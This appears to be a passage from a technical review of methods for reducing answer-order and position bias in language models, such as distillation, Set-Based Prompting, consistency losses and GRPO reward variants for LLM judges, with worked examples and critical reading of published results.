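Liusie and colleagues also cover black-box teachers, which return text but no probabilities. The program puts the options in a random order, asks the teacher for one answer, and repeats this $N$ times. The share of answers that choose each option's content estimates $\bar{P}$, and the student's loss becomes the average of $-\ln P_\theta(\tilde{a}_i \mid x, \sigma)$ over the sampled answers $\tilde{a}_i$. On RACE++, using more than 32 samples per question did not improve results further.

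Their students were RoBERTa and DeBERTa models with 110 or 330 million parameters, far smaller than the teachers. For harder tasks they added an error-correction version. Its student also receives one answer sampled from the biased teacher and learns to turn it into the averaged prediction, so this version still needs one run of the large model for every question. The table shows the largest DeBERTa student on RACE++ and on judging the coherence of summaries from the SummEval dataset, where the teacher was FlanT5-11B. Permutation sensitivity is the average distance between the predictions for two different orders, and is zero for an order-invariant model.

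| Model | RACE++, accuracy | RACE++, sensitivity | Coherence, accuracy | Coherence, sensitivity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Teacher, one order | 61.2% | 0.67 | 61.6% | 0.42 |
| Teacher, averaged | 68.3% | 0 | 68.9% | 0 |
| Student | 47.9% | 0.11 | 65.1% | 0.04 |
| Error-correction student | 68.1% | 0.25 | 66.1% | 0.03 |

On coherence, a model with about 3% of the teacher's parameters was more accurate than the teacher given a single order, and far more stable. On RACE++, the error-correction student nearly matched the averaged teacher's accuracy but remained fairly sensitive to order. This is to be expected, since its input includes an answer from the biased teacher.

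Training probably broke down in some of the plain student's runs on RACE++, which may explain its failure there. Liusie and colleagues attribute the failure to the student's small size. Its 47.9% is an average of four runs with a standard deviation of 21 points, which is what two runs at 26.9% and two at 68.9% would give. RoBERTa-large scored 26.9% in the same test, about chance level, while the older and usually weaker BERT-base reached 45.6%. A successful run of the plain student may have matched the averaged teacher without any error correction.

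The method moves computation from answering to training. The error-correction student needed about 30,000 training questions on RACE++ to reach the averaged teacher's accuracy, which means 720,000 teacher runs if the teacher answers each in all 24 orders. After training, the student saves 23 runs per question, so it makes up for those teacher runs after a little over 30,000 questions. For coherence, 2,000 training examples were enough. In both cases Liusie and colleagues trained and tested the student on the same kind of task, so it is not a general replacement for its teacher.

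### Do the copies teach agreement?

Xu, Zhou and colleagues (2025), in *J4R*, object that a model learns from each copy independently, because nothing in training links a question to its reordered version. For supervised fine-tuning this is only partly true. Suppose a model gives the right content a probability of 0.9 in one order and 0.1 in the other. Its average loss is 1.20, compared with 0.69 if it gave 0.5 in both. Because the loss is logarithmic, it rises more in the bad order than it falls in the good one, so uneven answers raise the average loss even though the loss never compares the two copies.

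But this pressure applies only to the correct answer. Suppose a model gives Jupiter, the correct answer, a probability of 0.4 in two orders of the planet question, but gives 0.5 to Venus in the first order and to Saturn in the second. Its answer changes from one wrong planet to another, yet its loss is the same as if it had given Venus 0.5 both times.

The objection is stronger for reinforcement learning, where a right answer typically earns a reward of 1 and a wrong one 0. A model that is right 90% of the time in one order and 10% in the other earns the same average reward as one that is right 50% of the time in both. Zheng and colleagues (2026) warn that scoring each order separately can reinforce a favourable order while the model fails in others.

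Xu and colleagues tested this with CompassJudger-7B, a model that judges pairs of answers. They trained it with reinforcement learning on about 10,000 pairs and varied how the two orders entered the training. "Linked" means the rewards for the two orders are compared with each other. ReasoningJudgeBench is their own test, with 1,483 pairs.

| Training data | Relative training time | JudgeBench, consistency | JudgeBench, consistent accuracy | ReasoningJudgeBench, consistency | ReasoningJudgeBench, consistent accuracy |
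|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No further training | – | 68.9% | 49.1% | 68.6% | 37.7% |
| One order per pair, letters balanced | 1 | 73.4% | 52.0% | 75.5% | 41.3% |
| Both orders, separate | 1 | 76.0% | 51.1% | 71.6% | 38.8% |
| Both orders, separate | 2 | 77.7% | 51.7% | 78.0% | 42.0% |
| Both orders, linked | 1 | 81.1% | 56.9% | 80.5% | 45.0% |

For the same training time, using separate copies was not clearly better than balancing the answer letters. It made answers more consistent on one test and less consistent on the other. Doubling the training time helped, but the linked version still did better on every measure with half as much training time.

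The linked version's lead in consistency over the longer training is only 3.4 points on JudgeBench, or 12 of 350 pairs, and 2.6 points on ReasoningJudgeBench, or 38 pairs. Xu and colleagues give a single figure for each setting, so chance could explain part of the difference. A version that relied on linking alone, scoring answers only against both orders together, barely improved on the starting model.

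There is less evidence on whether a loss term that compares the copies helps in supervised fine-tuning, because neither Zong and colleagues nor Wang and Deng added one. Wang and Deng's judge had little room to improve, since only six of 99 pairs were still inconsistent. The LLaMA2-7B model trained on all orders of MedMCQA had much more room, since it still got at least one order wrong on nearly half of the questions it had originally answered correctly.

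## Building order-invariance into the loss or the input

Augmentation and distillation give every reordered copy of a question its own target, taken from an answer key or an averaged teacher. A loss can also compare the copies with each other. Guda, Francis and colleagues (2025), in *Quantifying and Mitigating Selection Bias in LLMs*, trained models using only such a comparison, so training required no correct answers.

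### A loss without an answer key

Their starting point is a measure they call the permutation bias metric (PBM). For each option's content, it takes the variance of the content's probability across all orders, and then averages over the $K$ contents. As in distillation, $P(a \mid x, \sigma)$ is the probability of content $a$ in order $\sigma$, and $\bar{P}(a \mid x)$ is its average over the orders:

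$$\text{PBM} = \frac{1}{K}\sum_a \frac{1}{K!}\sum_\sigma \big(P(a \mid x,\sigma) - \bar{P}(a \mid x)\big)^2$$

An order-invariant model has a PBM of zero. PPA can't serve as a loss because it counts choices, and a small change in the weights usually leaves the count unchanged. PBM responds to any change in the probabilities, so training can reduce it step by step.

For the loss itself, Guda and colleagues use logarithms of the probabilities and add an entropy term (their printed formula omits the sum over contents):

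$$\mathcal{L} = \sum_\sigma\sum_a \big(\ln P(a \mid x,\sigma) - \ln \bar{P}(a \mid x)\big)^2 + \eta\sum_\sigma H_\sigma, \qquad H_\sigma = -\sum_a P(a \mid x,\sigma)\ln P(a \mid x,\sigma)$$

The entropy $H_\sigma$ is zero when one option has all the probability and largest when all options are equally probable. Its weight $\eta$ is 0.1. Without the entropy term, a model could reduce the first term to zero by giving every option the same probability in every order, which would make its answers useless.

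Take a two-option version of the planet question, with only Jupiter and Mars. The table shows the loss for four possible models.

| Probability of Jupiter when listed first | Probability of Jupiter when listed second | Comparison term | Entropy term | Loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.80 | 0.40 | 0.892 | 0.117 | 1.009 |
| 0.50 | 0.50 | 0 | 0.139 | 0.139 |
| 0.95 | 0.95 | 0 | 0.040 | 0.040 |
| 0.05 | 0.05 | 0 | 0.040 | 0.040 |

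The model in the top row picks whichever planet comes first and has by far the highest loss. The entropy term gives equal probabilities a higher loss than a confident, consistent answer. But the loss is the same whether that answer is Jupiter or Mars, so training can also make a wrong answer consistent, as in distillation.

The entropy term also does less than the table suggests to keep a model away from equal probabilities. Entropy is flat at its maximum, so its gradient is almost zero when the probabilities are nearly equal.

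The logarithms also give more weight to changes in small probabilities. In the top row, the two planets' probabilities change by the same 40 points, but Mars contributes 0.64 to the comparison term and Jupiter only 0.25, because Mars has the smaller probabilities. With more options, changes in the probabilities of contents that the model would never choose could outweigh a change in its answer.

### Results and transfer

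Guda and colleagues trained three models with about 3 billion parameters each, using rank-1 LoRA adapters (the smallest possible) and at most 24 option orders per question. The datasets were ARC-Challenge, MedMCQA, TeleQnA (questions on telecommunications) and QASC (school science questions with eight options). In the table, "changed answers" is the share of questions on which the model's answer changes when the options are listed in reverse. Each cell gives the value before and after training on the same dataset.

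| Model and dataset | PBM | Changed answers | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-3B, ARC | 0.027 → 0.015 | 20.0% → 18.7% | 80.4% → 80.8% |
| Qwen2.5-3B, TeleQnA | 0.021 → 0.018 | 58.7% → 60.9% | 54.6% → 54.4% |
| Qwen2.5-3B, MedMCQA | 0.058 → 0.036 | 89.6% → 90.3% | 48.1% → 48.0% |
| Qwen2.5-3B, QASC | 0.011 → 0.003 | 20.6% → 11.9% | 89.5% → 97.0% |
| Llama3.2-3B, ARC | 0.009 → 0.003 | 51.7% → 13.7% | 51.8% → 53.4% |
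| Llama3.2-3B, TeleQnA | 0.005 → 0.000 | 55.7% → 33.1% | 45.4% → 38.3% |
| Llama3.2-3B, MedMCQA | 0.017 → 0.000 | 81.3% → 21.2% | 37.0% → 32.1% |
| Llama3.2-3B, QASC | 0.005 → 0.003 | 65.4% → 12.6% | 48.9% → 95.1% |

PBM fell every time, and the Llama model's answers became much more stable. Guda and colleagues report an average accuracy gain of 20% across the three models, but this is a relative gain and most of it comes from QASC. The Llama model lost 7 points on TeleQnA and 5 on MedMCQA.

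The claim that the Qwen model changed 90% of its answers on MedMCQA is hard to believe, because the model would have to be right in exactly one of the two orders on at least three quarters of the questions. The preprint also gives two conflicting sets of results for the third model, Phi-2.

The Llama results on MedMCQA look like the equal-probability failure, despite the entropy term. PBM rounds to 0.0000, so the probabilities hardly move when the order changes, yet the answer changes on a fifth of the questions. This can happen only if the leading options on those questions are within a few percentage points of each other.

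Guda and colleagues also claim that the training transfers to datasets the model was not trained on, but the transfer results in their appendix are much worse than the results in their summary table. The table shows less bias in every row and better accuracy in most. However, in all seven rows for Llama and Qwen, the averages match the results of models trained on the test dataset itself, so they don't seem to measure transfer. In the appendix, when Llama was trained on one dataset and tested on another, its PBM fell in all 12 combinations, but so did its accuracy, and it changed its answers more often in nine.

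The worst case was training on TeleQnA and testing on QASC. The share of changed answers rose from 65.4% to 99.5%, and accuracy dropped from 48.9% to 13.7%, barely above the 12.5% expected from guessing, even though PBM improved from 0.0046 to 0.0012. A low PBM is therefore evidence of stable answers only if the model is also confident. Phi-2 transferred better, with fewer changed answers in nine of its 12 combinations, but conflicts in its figures make this result hard to rely on.

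### Removing the order from the input

Another approach is to keep order information from reaching the model. McIlroy-Young, Olson and colleagues (2024) do this with Set-Based Prompting in *Order-Independence Without Fine Tuning*.

A language model gets information about order from position codes, which depend on each token's place in the text, and from the attention mask, which lets each token draw information only from itself and earlier tokens. Because of the mask, the model's representation of the second option in an ordinary prompt can depend on the first option, but not the other way round.

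Set-Based Prompting changes both. Every option starts at the same position number, and no option can draw on another. The text after the options continues from the end of the longest one and can draw on all of them. Suppose the planet question takes up ten tokens and each planet one:

| Text | Ordinary position | Set-Based position | Options it can draw on, ordinary prompt | Other options it can draw on, Set-Based Prompting |
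|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mars | 11 | 11 | none | none |
| Jupiter | 12 | 11 | Mars | none |
| Venus | 13 | 11 | Mars, Jupiter | none |
| Saturn | 14 | 11 | Mars, Jupiter, Venus | none |
| "Answer:" | 15 | 12 | all four | all four |

Attention takes a weighted sum over the tokens it can draw on, and a sum doesn't depend on the order of its terms. Once the position codes and the mask are the same for every order of the options, the terms and their weights are the same too. This is true in each layer, so the model's output is identical for all 24 orders.

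In this format, the options appear in quotation marks without letters, and the evaluator compares the probabilities of their full texts. McIlroy-Young and colleagues found that numbering the options improved accuracy but removed the guarantee. Part of the guarantee should still hold, because reordering the lines has no effect if each option keeps its number. If the numbers move to different options, the input changes and symbol bias can return.

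Set-Based Prompting works on existing models without training, but it often lowers accuracy. McIlroy-Young and colleagues tested it on models from the GPT-2, Llama 2, Llama 3 and Mistral families. On CommonsenseQA, a model's accuracy with the method was usually higher than the share of questions it got right with ordinary prompts in both the original and the reversed order, and lower than the share it got right in at least one. Llama 3 8B Instruct fell below this range. On MMLU, they compared the method with ordinary prompts in all 24 option orders. The Llama 2 models did about as well with it as with a typical order, or better, while Llama 3 did about as badly as with its worst order.

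They suggest three reasons for the losses. First, the model does less computation because the mask removes some connections between tokens. Second, the model can't compare an option with earlier ones while reading it, so it can only compare them after the list. Third, the input is unfamiliar because no two tokens share a position in normal training. The changed mask keeps the options familiar, since the model processes each one as if it were the only option after the question. The model attends to several tokens at the same position only when it processes the text after the list.

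The unfamiliar input probably affects instruction-tuned models most. The instruction-tuned Llama 3 did much better than the base model with ordinary prompts, when a question counted as correct if the model answered it correctly in either order. The two models were almost equal with Set-Based Prompting, which suggests that most of the benefit of instruction tuning was lost.

### Fine-tuning on options without an order

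Unfamiliarity is a problem that training can address. Brown and McIlroy (2025), in *Order Independence With Finetuning*, fine-tuned Llama-2-7b and its chat version on 12,147 MMLU questions in the Set-Based format. They used LoRA and three passes over the data, and compared two losses. One was the ordinary cross-entropy loss on the text of the right answer. The other was a margin loss, which compares the right answer with the strongest wrong one:

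$$\mathcal{L} = \max\Big(0,\; m - \big[\ell(y^+) - \max_k \ell(y_k^-)\big]\Big)$$

Here $\ell$ is the average log-probability per token, as in PIF, $y^+$ is the right answer and the $y_k^-$ are the wrong ones. The margin $m$ is 1, so the loss reaches zero once the right answer's average token probability is about 2.7 times that of the most probable wrong answer. If the right answer's average is 0.30, the loss is 0.59 when the most probable wrong answer's is 0.20 and zero when it is 0.11.

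Brown and McIlroy's charts show that cross-entropy training lowered accuracy with Set-Based Prompting on all three test sets, while margin training raised it. This is better evidence for training on wrong answers than the PIF experiments offer, because the effect appears on every dataset and in both models. The margin loss compares answers with each other, which Xue and colleagues consider inferior to using a fixed target. It always uses the wrong answer that is currently most probable, whereas PIF uses a random one.

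The results on MMLU show only that the models learned their training questions, because Brown and McIlroy tested on the same data. Accuracy also rose on CommonsenseQA and ARC-Challenge, which were new to the models. On CommonsenseQA, both fine-tuned models scored higher with Set-Based Prompting than the original models did, even though the original models answered each question in two orders and got credit if either answer was right.

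Brown and McIlroy also fine-tuned models on ordinary prompts, and these did worse, but the published comparison tested them in the Set-Based format, which they had not been trained on. Without their scores on ordinary prompts, we can't tell whether guaranteeing order-invariance still lowers accuracy after equal training.

The fine-tuning did little damage to general language ability. Brown and McIlroy measured perplexity on Wikipedia articles, where a lower score means the model predicts the text better. Perplexity rose from 12.66 to 12.76 for the base model and fell from 17.04 to 15.36 for the chat model. They suspect it fell because the chat model partly lost its instruction training.

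The benefit didn't extend to summarising. Splitting excerpts from company reports into four blocks and removing the order of the blocks made the summaries worse, and fine-tuning on multiple-choice questions didn't repair them. The order of a report's paragraphs carries meaning, unlike the order of answer options, so the harm is not surprising.

### Guaranteed and learned invariance

Set-Based Prompting guarantees invariance for every question, including kinds that never appeared in training, because the invariance follows from how the model computes its output. Averaging over all orders at answering time gives the same guarantee but requires many runs. With PIF, reordered copies and the PBM loss, the model can only learn invariance. Learned invariance observed on one test set may disappear on another, as it did for the Llama model trained on TeleQnA.

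The guarantee requires marking where each option begins and ends and changing the model's internal code, which McIlroy-Young and colleagues had to do separately for each model family. A customer who can only send text to a commercial model therefore can't use it. The guarantee also covers only the order of the marked passages. Brown and McIlroy write that their approach "guarantees" a higher probability for the correct option, but the mathematics guarantees only that the model gives the same answer in every order, whether or not that answer is correct.

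### Training on the hardest order

How well a model learns to ignore order depends on which orders it is trained on. Random shuffling treats easy and hard orders alike, while Chen, Shen and colleagues (2025), in *PEARL*, train on the hardest order. Their method concerns the order of worked examples in a prompt, not the order of answer options, but the same principle could apply to answer options.

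With $p$ for the worked examples, $x$ for the new question and $y$ for its answer, the aim is

$$\min_\theta\; \mathbb{E}\Big[\max_\sigma \mathcal{L}(\theta;\, \sigma(p), x, y)\Big]$$

The goal is to find weights $\theta$ that minimize the average loss when each prompt's examples are in the order $\sigma$ that gives the highest loss. Trying every order takes too long when there are many examples, so a smaller second network proposes an order.

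This network reads the examples and the question and produces a table of scores, with a row and a column for each example. It then repeatedly divides the rows and columns by their sums until every row and column adds up to 1. The entries then work like probabilities of placing each example at each position, and the network samples an order from them. It learns to raise the language model's loss while the language model learns to lower it. An entropy term keeps the network from producing a blurred mixture of all orders, which would raise the loss only by garbling the examples. The researchers discard the network after training, so the method adds no computation when the language model answers questions.

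They fine-tuned Llama3-8B on 1,950 prompts from 13 tasks and tested it on 100 questions from each of four new tasks. The scores measure overlap with a reference answer, with a maximum of 100. The worst-case score comes from trying every order of the examples.

| Training | Two examples, average | Two examples, worst | Three examples, average | Three examples, worst | Four examples, average | Four examples, worst |
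|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 57.3 | 49.4 | 57.8 | 38.3 | 59.7 | 30.6 |
| Random shuffling | 57.5 | 48.6 | 56.1 | 39.7 | 57.7 | 31.8 |
| PEARL | 62.9 | 56.4 | 63.1 | 46.9 | 63.1 | 39.6 |

Random shuffling barely changed the worst case, while PEARL raised it by 7 to 9 points. Part of that gain is general improvement. With two examples, the average rose by 5.6 points and the worst case by 7.0, so the gap between them narrowed by only 1.4 points. With four examples, the gap narrowed from 29 points to 23.5, which still leaves the model very sensitive to order.

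Answer options are an easier case because a question with four options has only 24 orders. A training program could run all of them and train on the one with the highest loss, without a second network. This would target the worst-order accuracy that Zong and colleagues measured, but every training step on a question would require 24 runs.

### Training on reasoning from a prompt without the cue

Models that reason step by step can also rationalise a biased answer. An earlier paper, *Bias-Augmented Consistency Training Reduces Biased Reasoning in Chain-of-Thought* (Chua, Rees and colleagues, 2024), tries to prevent this by making the reasoning itself consistent. The researchers first have a model reason about a plain question. They then add a cue, such as a user's remark that the answer might be B, and fine-tune the model to give its original reasoning despite the cue. The cue points to a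 random option, so neither following nor avoiding it helps. The method needs no answer key because the model's own reasoning is the target.

They trained GPT-3.5 Turbo on remarks of this kind and tested it on new tasks. They measured how much more often the model picks a certain wrong answer when a cue points to it. For suggested answers, this difference fell from 23% to 3%, a reduction of 86%. It fell only to 16% for a control model, which they trained on its own reasoning without any cues. Across eight types of bias absent from the training data, the average difference fell from 43% to 27%, compared with 38% for the control.

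Some of these other cues pointed at a particular option. One was an irrelevant fact about the first letter of an option's text, and its effect fell from 14% to 6%. Another was a black square beside the right answers in the worked examples and beside a wrong answer in the test question, and its effect fell from 52% to 21%.

Position bias, however, barely changed. Chua and colleagues had the model judge pairs of chatbot answers in both orders. Swapping the order changed its verdict on 51% of pairs before training and 49% after, compared with 48% for the control. They suspect this is because the training teaches a model to ignore a piece of text, and swapping the answers adds no such text. The training also did not make answers more consistent across paraphrases of a question.

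The study has no good test of symbol bias. Chua and colleagues tried worked examples whose right answer was always A, but dropped this cue because it hardly affected GPT-3.5 in the first place.

Training directly on position bias would not have been straightforward either. The method needs a prompt without the bias to supply the target, and Chua and colleagues point out that a list of options always has some order. Set-Based Prompting, published three months later, removes this obstacle for models whose internals are accessible, because it presents the options without an order. The model's answer to that input could serve as the target for every ordering of the same options. The target would be only as good as the model's handling of unordered input, so fine-tuning the model on the Set-Based format first would probably make sense.

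## Rewarding consistent answers with reinforcement learning

Unlike Chua and colleagues' training, reinforcement learning needs no target text, because the model writes its own answers and a program scores them. This suits models that reason before they answer, since nobody has to supply the right reasoning. Most work so far concerns judges that compare two answers.

### How GRPO learns from a group of answers

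Researchers at DeepSeek devised Group Relative Policy Optimization (GRPO) in 2024 for mathematical reasoning. The model answers each prompt several times, with some randomness, and a program gives every answer a reward, for example 1 if it is right and 0 if it is wrong. With $R_i$ for the reward of answer $i$, and $\bar{R}$ and $\sigma_R$ for the mean and standard deviation of the group's rewards, the answer's advantage is

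$$A_i = \frac{R_i - \bar{R}}{\sigma_R}$$

Training makes answers with a positive advantage more likely and answers with a negative advantage less likely. If a model answers the planet question eight times and picks Jupiter twice, the mean reward is 0.25 and the standard deviation is 0.433. Each Jupiter answer then has an advantage of 1.73 and each wrong answer has an advantage of −0.58, so a rare right answer has a large effect.

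Every token of an answer shares the same advantage. With $\rho$ for the answer's probability under the current weights divided by its probability when the model sampled it, training maximises the average of

$$\min\big(\rho A,\; \text{clip}(\rho,\,1-\eta,\,1+\eta)\,A\big)$$

minus a small penalty for drifting away from the original model. The clipping stops any one batch of answers from changing the model too much. An older method, Proximal Policy Optimization (PPO), works in a similar way but usually trains a second network to estimate how good an average answer would be. GRPO uses the group mean instead.

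GRPO provides no training signal when all the rewards in a group are equal, so it can fail to correct selection bias. Suppose a judge always outputs A, and answer X is better than answer Y. Every verdict is right and earns a reward of 1 when X comes first, but is wrong and earns 0 when Y comes first. Because the rewards are equal within each order, every advantage is zero, and training on both orders does not change the judge. Zheng and colleagues (2026) call GRPO's failure to compare orders "permutation-blindness".

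A real judge would occasionally output B, and GRPO could learn from those samples. But if the judge outputs B 1% of the time, only about 8% of groups of eight samples would contain a B.

### J1 requires the right verdict in both orders

In *J1* (May 2025), Whitehouse, Wang and colleagues trained Llama models at Meta to reason about pairs of answers before judging them. They processed both orders of each pair in the same batch. Their consistency reward is 1 if the judge is right in both orders, and 0 otherwise.

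This doesn't help the judge that always outputs A. It is never right in both orders, so all its rewards are 0 and its advantages are still zero. The reward works better on a judge whose answers vary, like the earlier example that is right 90% of the time in one order and 10% in the other. If the samples are independent, that judge is right in both orders only 9% of the time, compared with 25% for one that is right half the time in each. Training with the consistency reward therefore pushes the model toward similar accuracy in both orders.

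The training data consisted of 22,000 synthetic pairs, 17,000 from real user prompts and 5,000 from mathematics problems. For the user prompts, a language model wrote a distorted version of the request and then answered it, which produced a worse answer to the original request. For the mathematics problems, the worse answer had a wrong result. No person had to label the pairs.

The table shows results for Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct on JudgeBench (350 pairs) and PPE Correctness (12,700 pairs of answers to questions with checkable solutions). "Unstable" is the share of pairs on which the verdict changes with the order of the answers. In the last two rows, the judge scores one answer at a time, so order can't matter, and "unstable" is the share of ties.

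| Judge | PPE, consistent accuracy | PPE, unstable | JudgeBench, consistent accuracy | JudgeBench, unstable |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Untrained | 30.2% | 44.1% | 32.3% | 37.4% |
| Plain reward, one random order per pair | 38.3% | 36.7% | 36.6% | 32.9% |
| Plain reward, both orders | 39.1% | 36.8% | 42.0% | 27.7% |
| Consistency reward | 43.9% | 28.7% | 45.4% | 26.0% |
| Scores one answer at a time, untrained | 42.9% | 25.1% | 46.3% | 26.9% |
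| Scores one answer at a time, trained | 53.8% | 9.4% | 57.7% | 8.0% |

On the larger test, adding the second order to the training data made no difference to stability, while the consistency reward cut the share of unstable verdicts by about 8 points. Accuracy in a single order hardly changed (59.2% with the plain reward and 58.4% with the consistency reward), but the judge was more often right in both orders.

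The consistency reward's 3.4-point lead on JudgeBench is less reliable, because another experiment suggests that noise could produce a difference nearly as large. Whitehouse and colleagues compared a reward of 1 for right and 0 for wrong with one of 1 for right and −1 for wrong. GRPO subtracts the mean reward and divides by the standard deviation, so the two schemes should produce identical advantages, unless they treat unreadable verdicts differently. Yet their results differed by 2.9 points on JudgeBench and by 6.3 points on a test with 205 pairs.

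Whitehouse and colleagues didn't use the consistency reward for their main models. The published scores of J1-Llama-8B and J1-Llama-70B match those of the models trained with the plain reward on both orders. They chose models by accuracy on RewardBench, which they ran in a single random order, so the selection didn't take consistency into account. J1-Llama-70B still changed its verdict on 20.6% of JudgeBench pairs.

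Scoring answers separately was the most effective change. Even the untrained Llama model did slightly better on JudgeBench this way than the pairwise judge trained with the consistency reward. To train the separate scorer, Whitehouse and colleagues gave it a reward of 1 when it gave the better answer of a pair the higher score. The advantage was smaller at 70 billion parameters, where the separate scorer led the pairwise judge by 4 points on PPE Correctness and tied it at 60.0% on JudgeBench.

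### EIS-GRPO compares the two orders with each other

Also in May 2025, Xu and colleagues introduced Equivalent Initial State GRPO (EIS-GRPO) in *J4R*. It keeps the plain reward and changes the comparison group. The judge answers a pair 16 times in each order, and each of the 32 answers has an advantage with two parts:

$$A = \frac{R - \bar{R}_{\text{both}}}{\sigma_{\text{both}}} + \frac{R - \bar{R}_{\text{order}}}{\sigma_{\text{order}}}$$

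The first part compares the answer with all 32 answers, and the second with the 16 in the same order. For the judge that always outputs A, the second part is zero as before. But half the rewards across both orders are 1 and half are 0, so the first part is +1 for every answer with X first and −1 for every one with Y first. Training now makes A more likely in the order where it is right and less likely in the order where it is wrong.

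This signal is weak when the judge is nearly certain of its letter. As with PIF's penalty, the gradient on a token's logit shrinks as the token's probability approaches 1. At a probability of 99%, it is a hundredth of the advantage.

The two parts affect a less extreme judge differently, such as one that answers correctly 12 of 16 times when X comes first and 4 of 16 times when Y comes first.

| Answer | Compared with both orders | Compared within the order | EIS-GRPO advantage |
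|---|---|---|---|
| Right, X first | +1.00 | +0.58 | +1.58 |
| Wrong, X first | −1.00 | −1.73 | −2.73 |
| Right, Y first | +1.00 | +1.73 | +2.73 |
| Wrong, Y first | −1.00 | −0.58 | −1.58 |

The comparison across orders treats all right answers alike, while the comparison within each order gives extra weight to right answers in the order the judge finds hard. Xu and colleagues use a similar example to explain why the comparison across orders barely improved their judge on its own.

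A more basic reason why comparing across orders does little alone may be that it changes the advantages but not the rewards, so a judge that is right in only one order still earns half the maximum. Subtracting a different mean changes how noisy the training is, but not the direction of the average update. Consistency itself earns more only if the reward depends on both orders, as J1's does. This doesn't explain why the version without the second part learned almost nothing, since the plain reward alone usually improves a judge.

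Linking the orders helped Xu and colleagues' judge more than balanced letters or separate copies did, but only with enough samples. On ReasoningJudgeBench, EIS-GRPO reached 74.9% consistency with 16 answers per pair, 72.5% with 24, 80.5% with 32 and 80.0% with 64. Ordinary GRPO with balanced letters and 32 answers reached 75.5%. The EIS-GRPO runs with 16 and 24 answers therefore show no advantage from linking, though the comparison is not quite fair because they used less computation. The 8-point jump from 24 to 32 answers, with little change on either side, could be a real threshold or a lucky run.

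Other kinds of training did worse on the same 10,000 pairs. Xu and colleagues had Llama-3.1-70B write out reasoning and verdicts, then trained their judge either to copy the correct ones or, using DPO, to prefer them to incorrect ones. Copying lowered JudgeBench consistency from 68.9% to 62.9%, and DPO lowered it slightly, to 68.3%. They suspect that imitating another model's reasoning caused the worse results.

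The finished 7-billion-parameter judge averaged 50.4% consistent accuracy over three reasoning tests, up from 43.6%. GPT-4o scored 47.2% and the best 32-billion-parameter judge 51.8%. OpenAI's reasoning model o1, which Xu and colleagues only prompted, was far ahead with 76.6%. On a test of judging helpful and harmless chat answers, however, the training lowered the judge's score from 83.3% to 77.8%.

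### PA-GRPO adds a reward for agreement

In March 2026, Zheng and colleagues combined a comparison across orders with a reward for agreement in Permutation-Aware GRPO (PA-GRPO). For a pair of answers they use both orders. For four options they use five of the 24, which are the four cyclic shifts and the reverse of the original list:

$$ABCD,\quad BCDA,\quad CDAB,\quad DABC,\quad DCBA$$

The reversed list breaks up the sequence that the cyclic shifts mostly preserve. The model answers eight times in each order, giving 40 answers per four-option question and 16 per pair.

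A program translates each letter back into the content it stood for, so that it can compare choices across orders. The reward for an answer is then

$$r = r_{\text{acc}} + w\,r_{\text{con}} + r_{\text{len}} + r_{\text{fmt}}$$

The correctness reward $r_{\text{acc}}$ is +1 for the right content and −1 for any other. The terms for length and format are smaller, ±0.1 and ±0.3. The agreement reward $r_{\text{con}}$ has the consistency weight $w$, which is normally 1, and its definition depends on the task:

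- For a pair, the program matches the first answer in one order with the first in the other, the second with the second, and so on. Both matched answers get +1 if they choose the same content and −1 if they don't.
- For four options, the program counts how often each content appears among all 40 answers. An answer gets +1 if it chose the most frequent content and −1 otherwise. If two contents tie for first place, all 40 answers get −1.

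Neither version of the agreement reward uses the answer key. The advantage compares each answer with all the others from the same question, whatever their order:

$$A = \frac{r - \mu}{\sigma}$$

Here $\mu$ and $\sigma$ are the mean and standard deviation over all orders and samples. If $\sigma$ is very small, the program sets the advantage to zero. Unlike the EIS-GRPO formula, this one has no part that compares answers within an order.

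The judge that always outputs A chooses X in one order and Y in the other, so every matched pair disagrees. The agreement reward deducts one point from all its answers, so subtracting the mean cancels the deduction. The judge's entire training signal therefore comes from the comparison across orders. The table leaves out the length and format terms.

| Method | Reward with X first | Reward with Y first | Advantage with X first | Advantage with Y first |
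|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain GRPO | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| J1, consistency reward | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| EIS-GRPO | 1 | 0 | +1 | −1 |
| PA-GRPO | 0 | −2 | +1 | −1 |

With four options, the agreement reward can train such a model toward a wrong answer. If the original order is Mars, Jupiter, Venus, Saturn, a model that always outputs A picks each planet once over the four cyclic shifts. In the reversed list, it picks Saturn again. Saturn is therefore the most frequent choice and earns the agreement reward, although the model's output doesn't depend on the options' contents. The advantage is +0.82 for both Saturn and the correct answer, Jupiter, and −1.22 for Mars and Venus. Without the agreement reward, only Jupiter would have a positive advantage.

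The reversed list causes this problem because the cyclic shifts already place each content at each letter once, and the reversed list repeats one of those placements for every letter. Zheng and colleagues still found that five orders worked better than the four shifts alone. Using all 24 orders instead of five raised consistent accuracy on TinyMMLU from 75% to 77%, or by two of its 100 questions, but took almost five times the computation.

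### When agreement and correctness conflict

The agreement reward is useful if the most frequent answer is right. If it is wrong, the two main rewards pull against each other. Without the length and format terms, a four-option answer earns:

| Answer | Reward | $w = 0.5$ | $w = 1$ | $w = 2$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Right, with the majority | $1 + w$ | 1.5 | 2 | 3 |
| Right, against the majority | $1 - w$ | 0.5 | 0 | −1 |
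| Wrong, with the majority | $-1 + w$ | −0.5 | 0 | 1 |
| Wrong, against the majority | $-1 - w$ | −1.5 | −2 | −3 |

When $w = 1$, a wrong answer that matches the majority answer receives the same reward as a right answer that differs from it. When $w > 1$, the wrong answer receives more.

Suppose a model answers the planet question 40 times and picks Venus 25 times and Jupiter 15 times. With $w = 0.5$, the advantage is +1.29 for Jupiter and −0.77 for Venus, the same as without an agreement reward. With $w = 1$, all 40 rewards are 0 and the model learns nothing about planets. Training would then favour answers based only on the small terms for length and format. With $w = 2$, the signs are reversed, so training makes the model more likely to pick Venus, the wrong answer.

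The formulas also imply that the agreement reward rarely helps on four-option questions. If the most frequent content is right, every right answer gets a reward of $1 + w$ and every wrong one gets $-1 - w$. Dividing by the standard deviation removes the size of the gap, so the advantages are the same for every $w$. If two contents tie, all answers lose the same amount, and subtracting the mean removes it. Apart from reducing the relative weight of the length and format terms, the agreement reward can change the advantages only when the most frequent answer is wrong, and it then favours that answer over the less frequent ones.

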